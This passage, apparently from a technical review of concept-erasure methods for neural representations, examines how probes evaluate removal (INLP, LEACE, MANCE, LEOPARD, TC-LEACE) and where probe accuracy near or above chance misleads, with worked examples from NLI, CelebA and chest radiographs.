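HSIC works best when the dependence is smooth. Akbari and colleagues explain that without a limit on how rapidly the functions it uses can vary, some function would show an apparent relation in any finite sample, even between independent variables, so they assume that any real dependence is smooth. Suppose an edit stored the concept in the last decimal digit of one coordinate, even for "yes" and odd for "no". Nearby vectors would have unrelated labels, so a test based on smooth functions and a nearest-neighbour probe would both detect almost nothing, even though a program that read the digit could recover every label.

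An adversary who knows how the edit works may also be able to reverse it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares several methods of making a language model's internal states less toxic. One of them, MiMiC, matches the means and covariances of the two classes. After this edit, a new probe detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the unedited states. When the researchers inverted the MiMiC transformation and trained another probe, its accuracy was 84.9%.

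Applying a fixed inverse to every vector cannot add information, so the first probe missed information that was still there. In this dataset, a text's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. An auditor who compared the 71.3% with that figure might have concluded that the edited states revealed only the topic.

### Description length and distance from chance

Saillenfest and Lemberger report accuracy and description length, which is the length of a code for the labels. A longer code should mean the concept is harder to learn from the vectors. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that gives the vectors of every class the same distribution, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. For gender in biographies, where the majority class made up 53.5% of the data, three methods ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

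| Method | Probe accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 kilobits |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 kilobits |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 kilobits |

LEOPARD removed the most gender information as measured by probe accuracy, but the least as measured by description length. Someone might therefore learn more about gender from LEOPARD's vectors than from FaRM's if they have few labelled biographies, and less if they have many.

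But a longer code is not always a sign of better removal. One dataset has 176,000 tweets with balanced race labels, so one could send all the labels in 176 kilobits without using the vectors. After removal, the reported description lengths range from 309 to 336 kilobits. A code can be this long if the probe often assigns high probability to the wrong label on new examples, since each such error adds many bits. At these lengths, extra length reflects the probe's overfitting more than the concept. A comparison with the length for shuffled labels would help, but Saillenfest and Lemberger give no value for vectors without the concept.

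Avitan and colleagues instead use the distance from chance described earlier. Their method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a neural probe and changes the vectors to reduce the probe's success, moving them only along directions in which natural vectors vary. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a second closed-form step. When they allowed accuracy on other concepts to fall by at most three points, MANCE++ brought accuracy on the target concept within half a point of chance in 32 of the 37 language-model settings where it could meet that limit. LEACE alone did so in five of 39.

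This is a large improvement, but the half-point figure is less precise than it looks. The evaluation probe is a small neural network with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps, similar to the probes that guide the edit. A larger or longer-trained network might detect more of the concept. The averages also leave out settings where a method could not stay within the limit. In one comparison, Obliviator's average distance from chance is zero, but that average covers only 13 of the 39 settings.

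The third problem is that the method produces a series of edited versions, and Avitan and colleagues report the one whose test accuracy is closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one point. If the true accuracy of 20 versions were two points above chance, each would have about a 6% probability of scoring within half a point of chance. If their errors were independent, at least one would do so 73% of the time. The real versions share a test set, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker. Choosing the version on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half would remove this selection bias.

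Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### When chance is good evidence

No finite set of probes can rule out every way of recovering a concept, but most uses of concept removal don't require that. A claim of removal can be limited to a named family of probes, as V-information is, and a chance-level score on held-out data is good evidence for such a claim.

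Suppose a company wants to prevent a logistic hiring model from using gender, and will train the model on edited vectors. A linear probe is then the right test, because the hiring model is also linear. The linear result from He and colleagues, 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, would be reassuring here, even though a neural network can recover the concept.

A hospital that releases vectors to outsiders can't control which probes they use, so it needs to test the strongest nonlinear probes available and give those probes any other labels the recipients might have, such as the diagnosis. If these probes still recover the concept, He and colleagues recommend nonlinear erasure that takes the main task into account, or safeguards such as access restrictions and data use agreements. Testing only linear probes is also insufficient when researchers remove a concept to see how a network's behaviour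 changes, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may still extract the concept when a linear probe can't.

The claim should also specify how many labelled examples the probe had. Consider two balanced, normally distributed classes of 768-dimensional vectors with equal variance in every direction, whose means differ by half a standard deviation. The best linear score has an AUROC of 0.64. A simple probe that uses the difference between the class averages in *n* training examples has an expected AUROC of roughly

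Φ(*D*² / √(2(*D*² + 4*d*/*n*))),

with *D* = 0.5 and *d* = 768. This gives 0.54 for 1,000 training examples, 0.59 for 10,000 and 0.63 for 100,000. With 1,000 examples, the probe would look almost like one at chance, although the vectors had not changed.

Differences in sample size may partly explain why two studies of CelebA give such different impressions of LEACE. Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on 1,200 photographs and found that linear methods left accuracy only four to seven points above the majority share. In the study by He and colleagues, attackers had roughly 23,000 photographs and reached AUROCs of almost 0.9. The studies also differ in their measures and selection of attributes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

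Finally, a researcher can check whether the probe could have found a surviving concept, starting with a test on the unedited vectors. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's study, the probe's accuracy for gender was 99.4% before the edit, so it could detect the original signal. This doesn't show that it could detect a weaker or rearranged one.

A stricter check is to plant a known signal in the edited vectors, for instance by moving the examples with the concept slightly in a random direction, or by increasing their spread so that only a nonlinear probe can separate the classes. The researcher then weakens the signal until the probe no longer detects it. If the probe reliably detects a planted signal that allows 52% accuracy but scores 50% on the edited vectors without a planted signal, a surviving signal of that kind and strength is unlikely.

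## Why a probe above chance does not prove that removal failed

A newly trained probe can beat chance even after a removal that worked. If an edit removes negation completely but leaves contradiction intact, a negation probe's accuracy with balanced labels will still be close to κ, the share of examples on which the negation and contradiction labels agree.

To lower this accuracy to 50%, an edit would also have to remove contradiction. If the main-task feature matches its label with probability *a*, the probe's accuracy is 1/2 + 2(*a* − 1/2)(κ − 1/2) by the earlier formula. For any κ above 0.5, this equals 50% only if *a* is 0.5, and then the feature is useless for the main task.

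### Adversarial removal stops near κ

Kumar and colleagues saw probe accuracy level off in this way when they trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI against an adversary that predicted negation. They varied the weight on the adversary's loss from 0.00001 to 2 and compared the results with ordinary training of the same length. Under adversarial training, the probe's accuracy stayed above 50%, and the level at which it stopped falling rose with κ.

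Successful removal would produce this result, but failed removal could too. In this experiment the removal was incomplete. The main-task classifier's spuriousness score, which measures its reliance on negation, was lower than after ordinary training but still well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets the score did not fall significantly.

They also started adversarial training from classifiers that made little use of the concept because they had been trained on data with a κ of 0.5. The spuriousness score then rose on both MultiNLI and Synthetic-Text, which means adversarial training had introduced the dependence it was supposed to remove.

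### Two encoders with the same probe accuracy

Theorem 3.3 in the paper by Kumar and colleagues shows why the probe's accuracy cannot reveal such a failure. In the theorem, a linear layer, the encoder, turns a frozen vector into a single number ζ. The main-task classifier and the adversary both predict from the sign of ζ. The frozen vector contains a concept feature *p* and a main-task feature *m*, each of which perfectly predicts its own label.

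The table gives an example. The clean encoder outputs *m* and ignores the concept. The other encoder gives *p* and *m* equal weight.

| Sentence pair | (*p*, *m*) | Clean encoder, *m* | Other encoder, (*m* + *p*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with negation | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Contradiction without negation | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Negation without contradiction | (1, −3) | −3 | −1.41 |
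| Neither | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |

Both encoders give every contradiction a positive number and every other pair a negative one. An adversary that predicts "negation" for positive numbers therefore has an accuracy of κ with either encoder. But the nearest examples are 1 from the boundary with the first encoder and 1.41 with the second, so max-margin training for the main task favours the second encoder, which uses the concept.

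The theorem's second part shows that the adversary may fail to correct this preference. Let the encoder be *m* cos θ + *p* sin θ, starting from the clean encoder at θ = 0, and let the adversary multiply ζ by a weight β. Training maximises the main-task classifier's smallest margin minus the adversary's smallest margin. For a small θ, the main-task classifier's smallest margin rises from 1 to about 1 + θ. If β is positive, the adversary's smallest margin is on the minority pairs, and it rises from −3β to about −3β + βθ. The encoder's objective therefore increases by about (1 − β)θ, so training moves away from the clean encoder whenever β is below 1. The paper assumes an equivalent condition on the relative strength of the two correlations.

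A more flexible probe would not identify the better encoder in this example. With several thresholds, it could recover negation perfectly from the clean encoder's output, because only pairs with negation have the values 1 and −3. The second encoder's output has two values, which show only whether a pair is a contradiction. The encoder that ignores *p* therefore leaks more about negation than the one that uses it, because the size of *m* happens to differ between the groups.

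The proof depends on reducing the representation to one number. Kumar and colleagues justify this by noting that a linear main-task classifier uses only one direction of the encoder's output. A real adversary receives the whole vector and might detect the concept in other directions, so the theorem shows that equal probe accuracy can occur, but does not show that it is typical.

### What INLP does to a clean classifier

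INLP edits the vectors after the network is trained. Theorem 3.2 describes the damage its repeated projections can do to a main-task classifier that ignores the concept.

In the four clusters from the max-margin lemma, the first coordinate, *p*, identifies negation and the second, *m*, identifies contradiction. The clean classifier predicts "contradiction" when *m* is positive and is always right. But the max-margin probe for negation gives *p* and *m* equal weight, so INLP projects out the direction (1, 1).

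| Sentence pair | Original | After one projection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with negation | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Negation without contradiction | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Contradiction without negation | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first projection replaces *m* with (*m* − *p*)/2, which mixes the two features. Adding a negation word to a contradiction used to leave the classifier's score at 1, but now lowers it from 2 to 0, so a classifier that ignored negation becomes sensitive to it. The first and last clusters have also merged, and no later step can separate them, so even a retrained classifier could label at most 75% of the pairs correctly.

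A new probe can still predict negation with 75% accuracy, so INLP continues. Only one direction is left, and removing it sends every vector to the origin, which erases the information needed for the main task along with the concept. The theorem generalises this second step. Each projection shortens the vectors if the new probe's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the vectors have some length along it, so enough projections can erase all the information in them.

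INLP's choice of direction caused all of this damage, because κ is 0.5 in the example. LEACE would turn each vector (*p*, *m*) into (−*m*, *m*), which removes all information about negation and leaves the clean classifier's accuracy at 100%.

If κ is above 0.5, LEACE has the same problem as INLP. Suppose the concept is absent and the representation contains only *m*, which is +1 for contradictions and −1 otherwise. The average of *m* is then higher with negation than without it. INLP's probe can use only *m*, so the first projection deletes it. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it has to make the two averages equal, and with a single number it can do that only by making *m* constant. The failure in this case comes from the goal of making the concept linearly unpredictable when it correlates with the main task. Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the failure to probing classifiers and conjecture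 that other probe-based methods share it.

### Results on four datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on the same kind of clean classifier they used in their absent-concept experiment. They froze each classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP on datasets with different values of κ. Removing only the concept should not have affected these classifiers.

On Synthetic-Text, the accuracy of detecting number words eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster at higher values. At every κ except 0.5, accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. Using BERT instead of RoBERTa gave similar results.

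The exception at κ = 0.5 fits the explanation above. The first probe's accuracy on the real datasets was about 50% at this value, so INLP had nothing useful to remove. On Synthetic-Text the classifier was clean, but the representation was a plain sum of word vectors that still contained the ten extra copies of "pad". INLP therefore had a length feature to remove even at κ = 0.5, and could damage the main task while removing it.

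People usually stop early to limit such damage, but this can leave a classifier in the mixed state that follows the first projection in the example. At a κ of 0.8 on Synthetic-Text, main-task accuracy first dropped after six or seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability of a number word by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every projection, accuracy first dropped slightly later, and the change in probability was still about 10 points. Retraining also reduced the eventual loss of accuracy, but at values of κ above 0.8 the loss still exceeded 20% on the three datasets they report.

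Based on this experiment, they propose a sanity check that tests whether a removal method turns a clean classifier into one that uses the concept. The check compares the main-task classifier before and after the edit, so it does not depend on what score a probe should have. It does require a classifier known to be clean, which is hard to confirm outside synthetic data.

### Amnesic probing

The damage to clean classifiers also affects research on which properties a network uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a network's vectors and measuring how much worse the network performs. If removing part of speech makes BERT worse at predicting words, they infer that BERT uses part of speech for this task.

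Amnesic Probing (Elazar et al., 2021) used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's final vectors, then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. The words were visible in the input, so BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly without an edit. Removing coarse part of speech (12 classes) lowered this to 61.9%. Removing information about phrase starts or phrase ends changed almost nothing, even though probes had detected starts with 85% accuracy and ends with 83%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

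Kumar and colleagues object that INLP lowers the accuracy of classifiers that do not use the concept. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers use it. The method needs a way to distinguish the loss of the concept from other damage, and Elazar and colleagues had already included two controls for this purpose.

The first control removes the same number of directions at random. For coarse part of speech, INLP removed 264 directions, and removing 264 random ones lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. The second control restores the property by appending a short vector for each word's correct label to the edited vector, then training the prediction layer further. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% with coarse part of speech, but only to 73.8% with dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical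 relation to another word. For dependency labels, INLP had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, so it must have deleted much other information too.

Neither control fully answers the objection about correlated features. Suppose a clean contradiction classifier depends on one direction in a 768-dimensional space, and INLP deletes this direction because contradiction correlates with negation. Accuracy then falls to 50%. Deleting one random direction removes on average only 1/768 of the feature's squared length, so the random control does almost no damage. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the classifier uses negation.

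The second control is more informative here. If κ is 0.8, adding the correct negation labels can raise the classifier's accuracy to at most 80%, so a classifier that started at 95% would not fully recover. However, full recovery doesn't show that the original network used the property, because the network can learn to use it during the further training. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels to unedited vectors and trained further, accuracy rose three to four points above the original level.

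### More precise edits and better controls

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise edits. Mean projection computes the difference between each class's average vector and the average of all other vectors, then projects out these differences, so it needs only one direction per class. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each edit.

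| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

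For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so INLP provided no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their controls for all three. After either edit, adding the correct labels brought accuracy to about 97%, compared with 87 to 97% after INLP.

The random control for INLP can remove more of the space than INLP does. For dependency labels, INLP used 779 projections in a space with 768 dimensions, so some of its directions must have been redundant. Random directions are almost never redundant until they span the whole space, so 779 of them delete all of it. The comparison is therefore useless for dependency labels, and the failure in this column doesn't show that BERT ignores them.

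A single random control can also mislead by chance. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which studies networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, reports that results vary widely between sets of random directions. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes preserved the network's original accuracy and sometimes gave a much lower one. Repeating the random control many times would show how unusual the real edit's effect is, much as a permutation test does for a probe's score.

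Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that mean projection and LEACE make amnesic probing more reliable. Both methods reduce unrelated damage, but they still remove whatever makes the class means differ, including features relevant to the main task. In this experiment, the word to be predicted largely determines its own part of speech. Removing part of speech therefore also removes some information about which word it is, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. The results show that BERT's predictions depend on the removed directions, but they are weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical categories as such.

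### Why overall and within-label removal conflict

As explained earlier, if LEACE preserves a linear signal for the diagnosis in the radiographs, it must leave some information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove the same for any method that achieves linear guardedness, using the covariance between vectors and concept. Let *W* be the main-task label, *q* the share of examples with *W* = 1, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares with the concept among examples with *W* = 1 and *W* = 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors of these two groups, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ the covariances between vector and concept within them. The law of total covariance gives

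Cov(*h*, *Z*) = (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *q* *c*₁ + *q*(1 − *q*)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms come from examples that share a main-task label. The third arises because the main task correlates with the concept.

Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the left side to be zero, and guardedness within each main-task label requires *c*₀ and *c*₁ to be zero. When the labels are associated, both conditions can hold only if μ₁ = μ₀, which leaves no linear signal for the main task.

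In the earlier example with 100 sentence pairs, half were contradictions, and negation occurred in 80% of the contradictions and 20% of the rest. Suppose a main-task score averages +1 for contradictions and −1 otherwise. The third term is then 0.25 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.3, so the within-label covariances must average −0.3 to cancel it. The following scores do this:

| | Negation | No negation |
|---|---|---|
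| Contradiction | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| No contradiction | −2.5 | −0.625 |

The average score is 0 both with and without negation, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy outputs a constant. But anyone who knows a pair is a contradiction can tell from its score whether it contains negation. The main-task score is also biased now, because contradictions with a negation word are closer to the boundary than contradictions without one.

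The chest radiographs show the same bias. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC on RAD-DINO vectors from 0.949 to 0.614 for separating patients who had both pneumothorax and a chest tube from patients who had neither. For pneumothorax patients without a tube, the AUROC fell less, from 0.886 to 0.808. Overall, the linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis dropped by 0.176, from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC dropped by only 0.021, because the network could recover nonlinear information about the diagnosis.

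He and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts this cost before the edit. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and the main-task label shifts them equally with and without the concept. If the AUROC among examples with the same concept label is Φ(Δ/√2), linear guardedness lowers it to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

for pairs in which the positive example has the concept and the negative one lacks it. Here β is again the association between the labels. With β = 0.771 and an initial AUROC of 0.886, the formula gives 0.609. This is close to the measured 0.614, although the edit also lowered the AUROC among patients without a tube, which the formula assumes it does not. Across the 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, predictions from the unedited vectors missed the average loss on pairs with different concept labels by only about 0.003.

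SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the vectors and the main-task label. It still faces the conflict, because it also makes the overall covariance with the concept zero. The equation then implies that information about the concept remains within each main-task label.

### Removing only the within-label signal

If the recipients of the vectors are supposed to know the main-task label, they already have whatever it reveals about the concept. He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which removes *c*₀ and *c*₁ and leaves the third term alone. It applies the LEACE formula to a concept with two components. The first is *Z* − ρ₀ when *W* = 0 and zero otherwise, and the second is *Z* − ρ₁ when *W* = 1 and zero otherwise. For two yes-or-no labels, this removes at most two directions. Fitting the method requires both labels, but the resulting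 edit is the same for every vector, so it can be applied without them.

After TC-LEACE, the covariance with the concept in the fitting data is exactly what the main task implies:

Cov(*h*′, *Z*) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(*h*′, *W*).

A linear probe for the concept should therefore stay above chance for as long as the main-task signal survives.

The table adds TC-LEACE to the earlier results for the radiographs. All values are AUROCs on new patients.

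| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE reduced the linear loss on the main task from 0.176 to 0.042. In an audit of all patients, it would score worse than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), but among patients with the same diagnosis, the two edits leaked about equally. LEACE's additional loss came mainly from hiding information that the diagnosis already reveals.

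Neither edit prevented a neural network from detecting tubes. A logistic attacker did slightly better within diagnoses after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.624 against 0.606. This is probably because TC-LEACE estimates one of its 768-dimensional directions from only about 100 patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax.

The advantage was less clear on CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated. He and colleagues measured the part of the linear loss that comes from comparing photographs with different concept labels. Across four image networks, TC-LEACE reduced this part from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. The p-values were 0.014–0.039 but rose to 0.056–0.109 after the Holm correction for the 12 hypotheses tested, so the improvement over all pairs was not significant.

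TC-LEACE helped most where the theory predicts, removing about two thirds of this loss in the third of the pairs with the strongest association. It did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest association, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one and has almost no correlation to preserve there.

### When 50% is the right target

For a balanced concept, 50% remains the right reference value if the concept is equally common under both main-task labels in the probe's data. The main-task label then doesn't help predict the concept, so a held-out score clearly above 50% means that the vectors contain other information about the concept. Researchers can often create this situation by sampling equal numbers from the four combinations of labels, but this makes the dataset smaller. Only 170 of the 19,237 radiographs show a tube without pneumothorax, so a balanced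 sample could contain at most 680 images.

The target is also right when nobody should be able to infer the concept, even through the main task. A hospital might release vectors without diagnoses and want to prevent recipients from guessing who had a chest tube. An employer might require a hiring model to select men and women at the same rate. In such cases it doesn't matter whether a probe uses the concept itself or a correlated feature, and TC-LEACE would be the wrong method because it is designed to preserve that correlation.

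Meeting this target limits accuracy on the main task, whatever method is used. In the earlier example, 80% of the pairs with negation and 20% of the pairs without it are contradictions. If the vectors are fully independent of negation, any classifier that receives only them must answer "contradiction" at the same rate *r* in both groups. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − *r*| in the group with negation and |*r* − 0.2| in the group without it, which add up to at least 0.6. The groups are equally large, so its overall error is at least 30%, and its accuracy cannot exceed 70%.
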